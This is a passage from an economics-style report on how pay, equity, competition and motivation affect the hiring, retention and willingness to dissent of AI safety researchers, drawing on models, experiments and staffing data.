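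These arguments depend on what a safety researcher does when no one rewards her for it. A flat salary works if she cares about the job. If she doesn't, she works only the 40 hours she enjoys, or possibly fewer, and the company can't easily tell.

### Competition for talent and bonus culture

*Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2015) explains why competition can force companies to pay bonuses even when they do a lot of harm.

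In their model, workers differ in talent and employers can't see who has it. A higher fixed salary attracts everybody, while a higher bonus for measured output attracts mainly talented workers, who expect to earn it. Companies competing for talented workers have to raise the bonus until less talented workers no longer want the same contract, and this pushes the bonus above the level that would be best for the work.

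This example uses numbers chosen for convenience to illustrate the size of the effect. Each worker puts effort a into an unmeasured task and effort b into a measured one, and each unit of either is worth $1 to the company. She gets 70 cents' worth of personal satisfaction from each unit of a. Her effort costs her the equivalent of a²/2 + b²/2 + ab/2 dollars, so doing more of one task makes the other more tiring. Talented workers produce 0.3 more units of the measured output than others for the same effort.

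| | Best bonus for the work | Bonus for talented staff under full competition |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus per $1 of measured output | 50 cents | 80 cents |
| Effort on the unmeasured task | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Effort on the measured task | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Joint gain from effort to worker and company | $0.96 | $0.90 |

The talented worker produces more in total, and her pay goes up. But her unmeasured work falls by a third, and once the extra strain is counted, she and the company together are worse off than they would be with a smaller bonus. A company that cuts the bonus alone loses its best people. The result holds in this example as long as the less talented make up at least 57% of workers. If the unmeasured task also protects outsiders, the loss is larger. Bénabou and Tirole list risk management, cooperation and long-term investment among the activities that get less effort.

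A lack of competition is also harmful. A single dominant employer gives ordinary workers incentives that are too weak, because doing so lets it pay talented workers less. Total welfare is therefore highest at an intermediate level of competition.

Whether the model fits frontier AI companies depends on how they structure pay. The distortion comes from bonuses tied to a person's own measured output. Large sums for joining or staying don't have this effect, and they seem to make up most of the money in the reported packages. AI companies can also read a candidate's papers and talk to former colleagues, so they need bonuses less to identify talent. The model applies better to yearly stock awards that managers give after a performance review, especially if the review counts launches and benchmark scores.

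A cap on bonuses would solve the problem in the simplest version of the model. In practice, a company could attract people in other ways, and Bénabou and Tirole mention outside consulting and easier terms for quitting. They treat these as wasteful substitutes for money, but easier terms for quitting are valuable in themselves to someone who might need to resign over a safety problem. OpenAI made this kind of concession when it removed its vesting cliff, though not because of a cap on bonuses.

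### Motivated workers and rival offers

Some people accept less money to work for an employer whose purpose they share. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models such workers, with doctors, teachers and researchers as examples.

A worker in their model puts effort into a project that may succeed or fail. If it succeeds she gets a bonus, b, and also a personal benefit, θ, from having advanced a purpose she believes in. Her effort equals b + θ, so the employer can replace part of the bonus with purpose and get the same work. When her outside option is good enough to matter, the employer has to pay

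b = √(2 × (u − w)) − θ,

where u is the value of that outside option and w is her fixed wage. The outside market sets the square-root term, and her motivation sets the discount.

Suppose a researcher values a safety organisation's purpose at $300,000 a year, and a commercial laboratory offers her $800,000. The safety organisation can keep her for $500,000, which is 38% less. If the laboratory's offer rises to $5 million, she would still give up $300,000, but the safety organisation must pay her $4.7 million, only 6% less than the laboratory.

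A safety organisation can't keep a researcher once a rival's offer is high enough. If her work is worth $2 million a year to the organisation, it can pay her at most that much. If she values its purpose at $300,000 a year, a rival offer above $2.3 million will win. Besley and Ghatak's general condition is that success must be worth at least as much to the mission-driven employer and its worker together as it is to a profit-seeking employer. Rosen's superstar effect raises the value to the profit-seeking employer each time training budgets grow, so a researcher may leave even though she cares as much about safety as she did before.

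The discount may grow with pay. Sanders and Schneier cite studies in which industrial research jobs that let people publish attract staff for roughly 20% less pay than comparable jobs that don't. If researchers would also give up 20% of a $25 million package, an employer with an attractive purpose could save $5 million but would still have to pay $20 million. Frontier companies with a strong safety reputation could pay that, but a university or public institute could not.

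Rising pay also makes it harder for the mission-driven employer to select motivated staff, because a low salary discourages people who don't care about the mission. When the safety organisation pays $500,000 and others pay $800,000, anyone who applies must value the job itself at $300,000 or more. Once it matches the outside offer, people who don't care about its purpose have as much reason to apply there as elsewhere. Interviewers can't see exactly how motivated each applicant is, which is why Amodei reportedly worries about new recruits. The model avoids this problem by assuming that employers can. Economists have tested this kind of selection in experiments.

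Low pay is a poor filter for commitment, though, because it also excludes committed people who can't afford the pay cut and lets in people who are already wealthy. Whether a pay rise makes a safety team more or less committed depends on how many committed and uncommitted people would then apply, which is an empirical question.

In the model, organisations that match workers to a purpose they share get more effort with smaller bonuses than other organisations do. Within any one organisation, though, a bigger bonus still increases effort, so a hard-working team on low pay isn't evidence that low pay makes people work hard.

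The discount lasts only while staff believe in the purpose. Besley and Ghatak describe "mission drift", in which an employer recruits people for one purpose and then pursues another. If a company that promised caution starts to hurry releases, θ falls, and the company must pay more to keep the same people. An outsider could easily mistake the higher pay for a response to competition, even if no rival had made a new offer. Besley and Ghatak suggest that trustees who guard the mission could help prevent mission drift.

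### The cost of dissent

None of these models includes a decision to object. A rough formula for what an objection would cost a researcher is

p × (U − O) + q × V + d × E.

Here p is the chance that the company fires her, U is her unvested equity and O is the part of U that a new employer would replace. V is her vested equity, and q is the chance that she loses it, perhaps because her contract lets the company take it back. E is her total holding, and d is the fall in the share price that her objection causes.

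Suppose she holds $16 million in shares, of which $10 million has vested and $6 million has not, and she is thinking of publishing a warning. She puts her chance of dismissal at 50%. A rival would replace $4 million of the unvested shares. She sees a 10% chance of losing the vested ones, and she expects the share price to fall by 0.5%. The cost is

0.5 × ($6m − $4m) + 0.1 × $10m + 0.005 × $16m = $1m + $1m + $0.08m = $2.08 million.

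| Situation | Unvested equity | Vested equity | Share price | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $1.00m | $1.00m | $0.08m | $2.08m |
| No employer replaces anything | $3.00m | $1.00m | $0.08m | $4.08m |
| A rival replaces all $6 million | $0 | $1.00m | $0.08m | $1.08m |
| The company can't touch vested equity | $1.00m | $0 | $0.08m | $1.08m |
| Full replacement and secure vested equity | $0 | $0 | $0.08m | $0.08m |

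Competition between companies can therefore make dissent much cheaper. A rival that covers everything she leaves behind saves her $1 million compared with the starting case, and $3 million compared with having no rival willing to do so. A contract that protects her vested shares saves her another $1 million, leaving only $80,000 at risk.

But competition also increases the amount at stake. If her unvested equity triples to $18 million and the rival would still replace two-thirds of it, the part she might lose rises from $2 million to $6 million, and the total cost of the warning rises to at least $4.08 million. The rival may also withdraw its offer after reading what she wrote. A company may be glad to hire a talented researcher who has criticised its competitor, but less so if she has called the whole industry reckless.

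Objecting inside the company would cost her far less. With a 5% chance of dismissal, a 1% chance of losing the vested shares and no effect on the share price, her expected loss would be $200,000. So even large equity holdings may do little to discourage a first complaint to a manager, but they matter more when the manager ignores it and she has to decide whether to go further.

The sign of d is also uncertain. Suppose her warning removes a 5% chance of an accident that would have cut the share price by 20%. This raises the expected value of her shares by 1%, or $160,000, which is twice what she loses from the bad publicity. A shareholder can therefore have a selfish reason to speak up, provided the danger would hurt the company.

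The formula leaves out salary, legal fees, lost friendships and lost access to the models. It also slightly overstates the share-price loss, because a fall in the price of shares she has already forfeited doesn't hurt her. The probabilities are her own guesses, so a vague threat from a lawyer could raise q from 1% to 10%, which adds $900,000 to the cost even if the company would never carry out the threat.

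### How wealth changes the weight of a loss

Losing $2.08 million would ruin some people but only annoy those with much more wealth. Economists often describe this with logarithmic utility, which assumes that each doubling of wealth improves a person's life by the same amount, so going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. The utility lost is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of wealth before the loss to wealth after it.

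The best argument that high pay helps people to object is that the same loss matters less to someone with more wealth. A loss of $2.08 million leaves someone who has $16 million with 87% of her wealth, and its weight is ln(16 ÷ 13.92), or 0.14. The same loss leaves someone who has $3 million with 31%, and its weight is ln(3 ÷ 0.92), or 1.18, more than eight times as much.

The comparison holds the loss fixed, but in practice the loss often grows with the wealth. If the company's share price doubles, our researcher has $32 million, but her expected loss also doubles, to $4.16 million. Its weight is still 0.14, so she is no freer than before. If she had instead acquired another $16 million in a bank account, the weight would have fallen to 0.07.

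Using the average loss of $2.08 million also understates how bad the risk feels, because she makes the decision only once. Suppose the company can take back her vested shares only if it also dismisses her. She then has a 50% chance of losing $80,000, a 40% chance of losing $2.08 million and a 10% chance of losing $12.08 million. Weighing each outcome separately and then averaging gives 0.20 instead of 0.14. The same method changes the ranking of the remedies.

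| Situation | Average loss | Weight of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2.08m | 0.20 |
| A rival replaces all unvested equity | $1.08m | 0.10 |
| The company can't touch vested equity | $1.08m | 0.07 |
| She has sold her vested shares for cash | $1.03m | 0.07 |

Full replacement and secure vested equity save her the same amount of money on average, but secure equity reassures her more because it removes the small chance of losing most of what she has. Only data on real whistleblowers can show whether people weigh the decision to give a warning this way.

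For a researcher, selling vested shares works almost as well as having a contract that protects them. The sale makes her no richer (and somewhat poorer after tax), but the risk weighs about a third as much because the company can't easily take back money that an investor has paid her. She can't sell during a lock-up.

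## Experiments and wage data on who takes better-paid jobs

Economists have measured who responds to higher pay in other labour markets. Some studied jobs that people will take only if the pay outweighs their moral objections. Others studied research and public health, where people value the work itself and employers worry that higher pay will attract the wrong applicants.

### Wages in industries that people think immoral

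Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, tested two predictions. Employers should have to pay more for work that people think immoral, and the workers who take it should be those who mind least. In their model, a worker accepts a job if

w − c − θ × I ≥ u.

Here w is the wage, c is the cost of her effort, I is how immoral people think the job is, θ is how much she minds doing such work, and u is the value of her outside option.

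Suppose five people would each do a harmless job for $100,000 but would want an extra $0, $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000, respectively, to do a harmful one. An employer that needs three of them has to pay each $120,000. The two with the strongest scruples turn the job down, and the person with none earns $20,000 more than she would have accepted.

To test whether real wages follow this pattern, Schneider and colleagues chose 20 Swiss industries, including tobacco, weapons and gambling, and had 177 students rate how moral each one was. Their own choice of industries could have biased the result, so research assistants who didn't know the research question chose a second set of 50. Another 45 students and 303 members of the Swiss public rated those. Schneider and colleagues then compared the ratings with wages from Switzerland's labour force survey for 2010 to 2016, using 32,638 observations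 for the first set of industries and 47,935 for the second.

In the first set, an industry one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) closer to the immoral end of the scale paid 14.8% higher wages. In the second set, the premium was 7.4% with the students' ratings and 9.1% with the public's. These figures adjust for factors including age, experience, managerial duties, location and industry size. The two lower figures are probably more reliable because the researchers did not pick the industries. But credit companies and weapons makers may pay well for reasons unrelated to morals, such as high profits, and wage records can't rule this out.

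### A laboratory market for harmful work

Experiments can rule it out because the researcher can change a job's morality and keep everything else the same. Schneider and colleagues ran the first of two experiments in Zurich in 2017, with 240 people.

Participants first played a game that measured their scruples. Each saw the roll of a die in private and reported a number to another player. Reporting a higher number earned them up to five Swiss francs more, but if the other player trusted a lie, that player lost money and a donation to UNICEF shrank by one malaria treatment. The 66 people who lied for gain counted as having weaker scruples than the other 174.

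Participants then competed in groups of six for work as advisers. In each of 15 rounds, they stated the wage they wanted, and a computer hired whoever asked for the least. In 12 of the 40 groups, the adviser recommended an option that benefited both a client and UNICEF. In the other 28, the adviser had to recommend the one harmful option out of ten and state in writing that it would save the most children. After each round, everyone in the group saw who had taken the work, with photographs.

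In this experiment, refusing the job could do some good, since a client might then get no bad advice. The second experiment, with 354 people in the autumn of 2023, removed that reason to refuse. Each group had four harmful jobs per round, and simulated workers did any that people turned down. Each job involved spreading a false statement about gun deaths and moving money from Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns against gun violence, to the National Rifle Association, which opposes gun regulation. A person who took the job could give up 0.20 francs of pay to move 0.40 francs instead of 0.60, but simulated workers always moved the full amount. Anyone who cared only about consequences therefore had a reason to take the job and reduce the harm.

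| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sought the harmful work: weaker scruples | 91% | 97% |
| Sought the harmful work: stronger scruples | 62% | 79% |
| Did the work in an average round: weaker scruples | 76% | 65% |
| Did the work in an average round: stronger scruples | 50% | 44% |
| Average wage premium over neutral work | 2.58 francs | 0.53 francs |

The premium nearly doubled the wage in the first experiment and grew over the rounds. The two types of people behaved alike in neutral work.

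In the second experiment, people with stronger scruples still avoided the harmful work, even though avoiding it helped nobody. One participant left a session for moral reasons, knowing this would not change the donations. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people dislike being involved in harm, or being seen to be, and do not mainly weigh the consequences. A third version of the job, which moved money from the National Rifle Association to Everytown, supports this. It offered the same chance to do good at the same cost, and 96% of people with stronger scruples sought the job.

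People with weaker scruples were overrepresented in harmful work, but many others did it too. Assuming each version of the job had the same mix of people, those with weaker scruples made up 28% of participants and about 37% of the people doing harmful work in the first experiment, and 54% and about 63% in the second.

Schneider and colleagues were surprised to find that workers in the harmful job gave up pay to reduce the harm 34% of the time, whereas workers in the beneficial job gave up pay to increase the benefit only 17% of the time. Higher wages in the harmful job may explain the gap, because people who earn more can more easily give up some pay. Adjusting for the wage reduced the gap from 17 percentage points to 10, and it was no longer statistically significant. Workers in the harmful job may also have wanted to make up for taking it. The researchers proposed both explanations after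 seeing the results, but the first offers some support for the idea that well-paid staff behave better in a harmful industry than poorly paid staff would.

Brun, Schneider and Weber (2020) publicly registered their first experiment three years after collecting the data, so the registration could not stop them from choosing a favourable analysis. They registered the second experiment in advance, and it again found both the premium and the selection.

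In a survey a few days before the first experiment, participants rated how willing they were to work in the 20 industries and for 26 well-known companies. They had not yet seen any question about morality. Those with stronger scruples were less willing to work for employers whose work other people considered immoral, but differed little from the rest in their willingness to work for neutral employers. The jobs were hypothetical, so the answers had no consequences for participants, but people who did more of the harmful work in the laboratory also said they were more willing to work in such industries.

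### Whether AI work counts as immoral

Schneider and colleagues did not include AI among the industries they had rated, and their method would suit it badly. They averaged outsiders' opinions, which makes sense for tobacco because most people agree about it. If half the raters thought AI work very moral and the other half very immoral, the average would be neutral and the model would predict no pay premium, even though many potential recruits would want a large one.

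A researcher's own opinion of the company is more useful here. In this example, four equally skilled researchers consider an offer from the same frontier company.

| Researcher | How much she cares about harm | What she thinks of the company | Extra pay she would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bea | Not at all | No opinion | $0 |
| Cleo | A lot | It makes AI safer | −$500,000 |
| Dina | A lot | It may do harm | $1 million |
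| Eve | A lot | It is reckless | $10 million |

If the company pays the same as other employers, it can hire Bea and Cleo, but it can't tell from their acceptances that one doesn't care about harm and the other cares a great deal. An extra $2 million also attracts Dina, and an extra $20 million attracts all four. So raising pay brings in people with more doubts about the company, whereas the usual fear is that money attracts people who don't care. This could help a safety team, since Dina is more likely than Cleo to look for evidence that the company is wrong.

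Some people may refuse harmful work at any wage. In the first experiment, 21.5% of those with stronger scruples never sought it, although they could have asked for up to 50 francs, about 17 times the going wage for neutral work. If Eve were like them, she would not join the company, whatever it offered to pay.

The two dice games also suggest that people's scruples depend on how they view the particular harm. In one game, 28% of participants lied for gain when lying threatened malaria treatments, compared with 54% in the other, where lying moved a donation from a gun-safety group to the gun lobby. Both experiments recruited from the same pool. A few other details of the game changed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people who would not take medicine from children felt less strongly about American gun politics. A person could likewise be scrupulous about privacy or fraud but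 unmoved by warnings about AI.

The second experiment resembles the choice facing someone who thinks a frontier company is dangerous and has an offer to join its safety team. The company will build its models whether or not she accepts, and from inside she might make them a little safer. Participants with strong scruples sought the comparable job most of the time, but about a fifth of the time they did not, and a safety team would want the people who stayed away. The stakes were only a few francs, though, and participants could be sure of reducing harm slightly, whereas a safety researcher may hope to prevent a catastrophe and may achieve nothing.

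### Scientists who accept less pay in order to publish

Freedom to publish is part of a safety researcher's independence, because her employer can more easily ignore a finding that she can't publish. Measuring how much salary scientists will give up for this freedom is hard, because better scientists may earn more even in jobs that let them publish. Suppose one biologist earns $130,000 in a job that lets her publish and another earns $100,000 in a job that doesn't. If the first is a better scientist and turned down $155,000 from a company that wouldn't let her publish, she gave up $25,000 a year to publish, even though she earns more than the second.

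Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, solved this problem by comparing different offers to the same person. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral position and looking for a long-term job. Sixty-six of them had more than one offer, 164 in total. For each offer, Stern recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it encouraged publication, and whether the biologist could continue her existing research.

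When Stern compared all the offers regardless of who received them, those with more scientific freedom paid slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. But among offers made to the same person, those with more freedom paid less. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes, puts the discount at about 20%. The underlying estimate is −0.19 on the logarithm of salary, which is a discount of 17% (1 − e^(−0.19)). The result was similar when Stern left out offers from universities.

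The method assumes that every offer was equally serious and that employers who allow publication don't differ in other ways that affect pay. Stern tested the first assumption by comparing accepted offers with rejected ones and found no evidence against it. The second is harder to check, and Williams notes that he could only try to address it through the design of the survey.

Williams also questions the motive. Published papers show other employers how good a scientist is, so a biologist may accept lower pay now to earn more later. Stern's data can't distinguish this motive from other reasons for publishing. A safety researcher who publishes to raise her future pay might stop once a secretive company offered her enough, whereas one who thinks the public needs to know about the dangers would be harder to persuade with money.

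Later work shows that scientists vary widely around this average. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs. Some would not give up publishing at almost any price, but more than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. This suggests that a company that forbids publication need not pay everyone extra, because it can hire people who don't mind. The study does not overturn Stern's estimate, since it relied on survey answers and Stern used real offers.

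Such a company may lose some of the best candidates. Those who rated their own ability highly or trained at top institutions wanted more money to give up publishing, and they cost more to hire even when they could publish. Sauermann and Roach found the same link between ability and the extra pay wanted for giving up publishing in *The Price of Silence*, an earlier survey of 1,400 junior life scientists. They warned that companies saving money by hiring people with little interest in publishing may get less able staff.

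The most successful AI researchers now give up much more than 17% of their potential pay for academic freedom. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to US Census data on employment for 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap five times as large as in 2001. An academic earning $300,000 would therefore give up 83% of the $1.8 million that industry would pay. Akcigit and colleagues also found that researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. This could be because of company rules, or because researchers move when they have already lost interest in publishing.

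### Three experiments on recruiting for public service

The biologists in Stern's study chose among job offers, so he could not observe who would have applied at higher salaries. Three recruitment drives for public service jobs provide better evidence on this, because researchers randomly varied the rewards before people applied.

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) reports an experiment in which a Mexican government programme announced different salaries at different recruitment sites. According to its abstract, applicants then sat exams measuring their intelligence, personality and motivation, and the programme chose at random whom to offer a job. J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* lists a sample of 1,920 people in 106 localities.

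Dal Bó and colleagues found that higher salaries attracted applicants with higher IQs, more suitable personalities and a stronger inclination towards public service. They found no sign that money attracted less motivated people. Higher pay also persuaded more candidates to accept, with a labour supply elasticity of about 2, so a 10% rise would bring in roughly 20% more workers. Higher pay helped most in municipalities with worse conditions, where recruitment was hardest. However, applicants took the motivation tests as part of a job application, so they had reason to appear committed, and those applying for the higher salary had more reason to do so.

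In Uganda, higher pay discouraged the most committed people from applying to be village health promoters for BRAC, a large development organisation. *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) studied this recruitment. BRAC University's summary of the paper describes two linked experiments in 2012, one on how expected earnings changed 6,845 women's opinion of the job and another on who applied among 4,863 potential applicants.

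Higher earnings brought in 36% more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill a vacancy. But women thought the better-paid job did less for the community, and the most socially motivated were less likely to apply. Deserranno found that such people stay longer and do better work, so BRAC lost some of its best candidates by offering higher earnings.

In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) studied a national recruitment drive for a new health care post in Zambia. They varied whether the advertisement offered career benefits but kept the wage the same. Career benefits attracted applicants who were on average less prosocial (less concerned with helping others), but this was true only of the less talented. The most able applicants attracted by career benefits were as prosocial as other applicants, and these were the people hired. According to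 Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the paper, they went on to deliver more services.

An employer can cope more easily when higher pay attracts uncommitted applicants, as in Zambia, than when it deters committed ones, as in Uganda. Suppose that 100 people apply for ten posts and 40 of them are committed. Better pay brings 36 more applicants, none of them committed. The committed share falls from 40% to 29%, but a good interviewer can still find the same 40 people. Now suppose that 15 committed people also decide not to apply and 15 uncommitted people take their place. Only 25 committed candidates remain, and better interviewing cannot make up for those who never applied. If one in five committed applicants also has the right skills, the employer has five suitable candidates for its ten posts instead of eight.

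Deserranno explains the lost applicants by arguing that people who know little about a job treat the pay as a clue. Her example in *Does higher pay attract better applicants?* is that high pay can suggest a task is hard or unpleasant. The Zambian post was also new, which may be why its applicant pool became less prosocial on average too. Mexicans probably had a clearer idea of what government work involved, so they learned less about it from a higher salary.

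A bigger income appeals to almost everyone, but promotion appeals most to people who expect to earn it, which may explain why the Zambian advertisements attracted so much talent. Zambia's recruiters could also choose the most able applicants. BRAC probably had less choice, since higher pay made its vacancies more likely to be filled at all.

### Jobs that pay hundreds of times more

The numbers from these studies don't apply to frontier AI companies. With an elasticity of 2, multiplying pay by 100 would multiply the supply of workers by 10,000, and the world doesn't have that many AI researchers. The estimate is useful only for moderate changes in pay.

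If people price their scruples, and the discount they accept for work that motivates them, in dollars and not as a share of income, both will matter much less at very high pay. The Swiss wage premium and Stern's discount are both percentages, but they don't show which way people think, because they come from ordinary salaries, where thinking in dollars and thinking in percentages would lead to much the same behavior.

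The explanations for these results apply to AI researchers better than the numbers do. An AI researcher can read about a frontier company and talk to people who work there, so she has less need to treat its general pay level as a clue to its purpose. She may know much less about a new safety post, particularly whether anyone will listen to her. A very large offer could suggest that the company takes safety seriously, or that it expects to ignore her and wants to compensate her for that. Deserranno's result is a reason for employers to consider what their pay signals about a job, but how a safety researcher would interpret a large offer is uncertain.

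The number of good candidates also matters. A company with hundreds of able applicants for a junior safety post can, like the Zambian recruiters, turn away people who came only for the money. But if perhaps twenty people in the world could fill a senior post, an offer that put off three of them would be a serious loss.

The biggest difference is that everybody in the Ugandan and Zambian experiments could agree that better health care was good. AI researchers disagree about whether a given company makes the world safer, so commitment to the employer and commitment to safety are separate qualities. An interview that tests for loyalty to the company's mission, as Anthropic's question about its stock may, would favour Cleo over both Bea and Dina. The safety team would probably be better without Bea, but by rejecting Dina it would lose somebody who cares about harm and doubts that the company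 is preventing it.

A frontier company could test much of this on its own applicants by advertising the same safety post at different salaries in different cities, as the Mexican programme did. It would need to ask candidates separately how much they care about AI risk and how much they trust the company, and to keep the answers from the people hiring so that candidates had no reason to exaggerate.

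## Staffing data on safety teams, public institutes and non-profits

No frontier company has published the results of such an experiment. Outsiders also do not know how many people work on the companies' safety teams, and have to estimate the number from staff pages, professional profiles and research papers.

### Counts of safety staff

The most recent count of safety staff inside the companies is from Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, which calls it a "rough estimate". According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, Olson found about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Mentat adds that OpenAI reportedly had around 200 safety staff and xAI two or three, which would leave about 170 for Anthropic and DeepMind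 together.

The 3.4% is a share of all 11,000 employees, including salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so it can't be used to compare the number of safety researchers with the number of capabilities researchers. If a third of the employees did research or engineering, the safety share of technical staff would be about 10%.

Mentat also points out that nobody has defined a safety role for this count. Alignment research, attacking models to find their weaknesses, policing abusive users and policy work are different jobs. Frontier companies also separate the researchers who explore new safety methods from the engineers who build those methods into products, and including the engineers could make the count much larger.

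An informal count from 2025 estimated that the whole field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The technical figure covers about 70 organisations, including the safety teams at frontier companies, so adding it to Olson's 373 would count some people twice. Each organisation's figure is a self-described intuitive guess based on its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published research. The count put DeepMind's safety team at 30, but a reader replied that it had more than 40.

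The same person had counted 300 technical staff in 2022, which would mean growth of 26% a year, but some of that growth came from adding organisations the earlier count had missed. A curve fitted to the 2025 data gave 21% a year. It assumed that every organisation had always been its current size, so DeepMind, for example, was counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This makes the early totals too high and the growth rate too low.

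Counting staff at known safety organisations also misses many people who do safety research elsewhere. A 2026 survey of research papers used a language model to classify papers by title and abstract, and it classed 954 as work on AI safety. Only 150 of these were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. The model did not reliably separate safety from related subjects such as fairness, so the 954 may include papers that many safety researchers would leave out.

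AI safety has plenty of junior researchers. Training fellowships in the field expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, several times the technical workforce in the 2025 count, and many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. But hiring managers say they lack senior people who can work without supervision and train the juniors. If a recent graduate leaves for a better offer, a safety team can probably find another within weeks, but losing a research lead may also leave the team unable to take on graduates.

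### Retention and movement between companies

SignalFire (2025), a report from a venture capital firm that tracks more than 650 million professionals, compared staff retention at AI companies. The retention rate was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* defines this rate as the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later, which is more exact than Fortune's (2025) description of it as covering people hired over the previous two years. Engineers were also eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse.

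SignalFire published its retention figures in May 2025, before most of Meta's largest offers, and nearly everyone in the report had passed the two-year mark by then. The figures show that Anthropic had high retention before the bidding became extreme, but they can't show whether it resisted the bidding, although TechRepublic presents its retention as striking because Dario Amodei refuses to match Meta's largest offers.

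More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left. The ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the summer of 2026.

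These ratios depend on both how many people leave and how fast the company is growing. Two companies with 1,000 researchers might each lose 100 in a year. If one hires 300 and the other 2,000, their ratios are 3 and 20, although their staff are equally likely to leave. Zeki's growth rates allow a rough correction. Anthropic's research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year since 2022. With 22 hires for each departure, the company has a net gain of 21 people for each one who leaves, so departures in a year come to about 7% of the staff it started with (152 ÷ 21). The same calculation for OpenAI, which grew by 97% a year, gives about 21%. OpenAI therefore loses staff at about three times Anthropic's rate, rather than the four times implied by the ratios. This assumes that both companies grew in 2025 at their average rate.

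Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former staff told Nolan that rivals' cash and shares in companies about to go public drew people away, but also mentioned low morale and frustration with Google's position in the race. In 2025, DeepMind started to delay some papers by six months and made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in its products. Zeki's researchers think these restrictions may have put off people who cared about research. They would matter even more to safety researchers, whose job is to find such weaknesses. Some biologists have accepted lower pay in order to publish, which suggests that DeepMind would have to pay more to keep such researchers even if no rival had raised its offers.

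*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of movement between employers, using about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. Li and colleagues classed a job as AI work if its title or description contained a term from their list, and followed people who left such jobs for another company. In 2022, 73% of these moves were to the top tenth of companies by AI hiring, up from 56% in 2010.

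The companies at the centre of this network changed often. In the United States, about 73% stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 91% in the network of other jobs. A company whose position improved by a typical amount was worth about 2.3% more the following year, after adjusting for workforce size. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $23 billion, far more than even a $300 million pay package. But this may simply be because people are good at spotting companies that are about to do well.

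The data show that AI staff were already gathering at fewer companies before the pay race of 2025. Because the data end in 2022, they cannot show what the race changed.

None of these datasets reports safety staff separately. Li and colleagues distinguish only AI jobs from other jobs and group subsidiaries with their parent company, so their data would not show a researcher moving from a safety team to a capabilities team at DeepMind. Zeki comes closer, since it classifies people by expertise. It found that specialists in language models and related systems made up 19.2% of those who left DeepMind but only 15.6% of those who joined. It also tracked the 29 people named as authors on the paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and found that 13 had left. The same method could be used to track the researchers named on a company's safety papers and compare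 them with those named on its capabilities papers from the same year.

The best figure for safety researchers as a group measures work in the field rather than retention by employers. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. But MATS is unusually selective, and the figure does not measure how many would have stayed in the field if offered several million dollars to leave.

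### Pay at public institutes and non-profits

Public bodies need some of the same people as AI companies, to test the companies' models and enforce the law. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares what these bodies offer senior technical staff. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government, the EU AI Office enforces European rules on them, and METR is a non-profit that studies what models can do on their own.

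| Employer | Base pay for technical staff | Top of range compared with AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 | 26% |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 | 41% |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 | 81% |
| AI companies' European offices | $241,000–422,000 | 100% |

The public-sector pay figures come from official pay scales and job advertisements. For the companies, Gardhouse and colleagues used a less reliable source, salaries that people reported to Glassdoor and Levels.fyi for the European offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Some company posts paid more than $724,000. METR is in California, so its pay range is not a fair guide to what a European non-profit would pay.

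The base salaries exclude equity, which accounts for most of the difference in pay. Someone who moved from the top of the companies' range to the top of the British range would give up $247,000 a year in salary. Including OpenAI's average stock award of $1.5 million would raise the loss to about $1.75 million, seven times as much. METR can nearly match a frontier company's salary, but it has no shares to offer. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic advertised $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, which overlaps with METR's range.

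A public body can do better than the EU AI Office by paying more for technical staff, who are the hardest to find. The British institute pays policy staff $49,000 to $74,000 and technical staff more than twice that, whereas the AI Office uses one pay range for engineers, policy officers and lawyers. Both public bodies still pay far less than the companies for every kind of job. Policy and legal staff in the companies' European offices earn $199,000 to $290,000.

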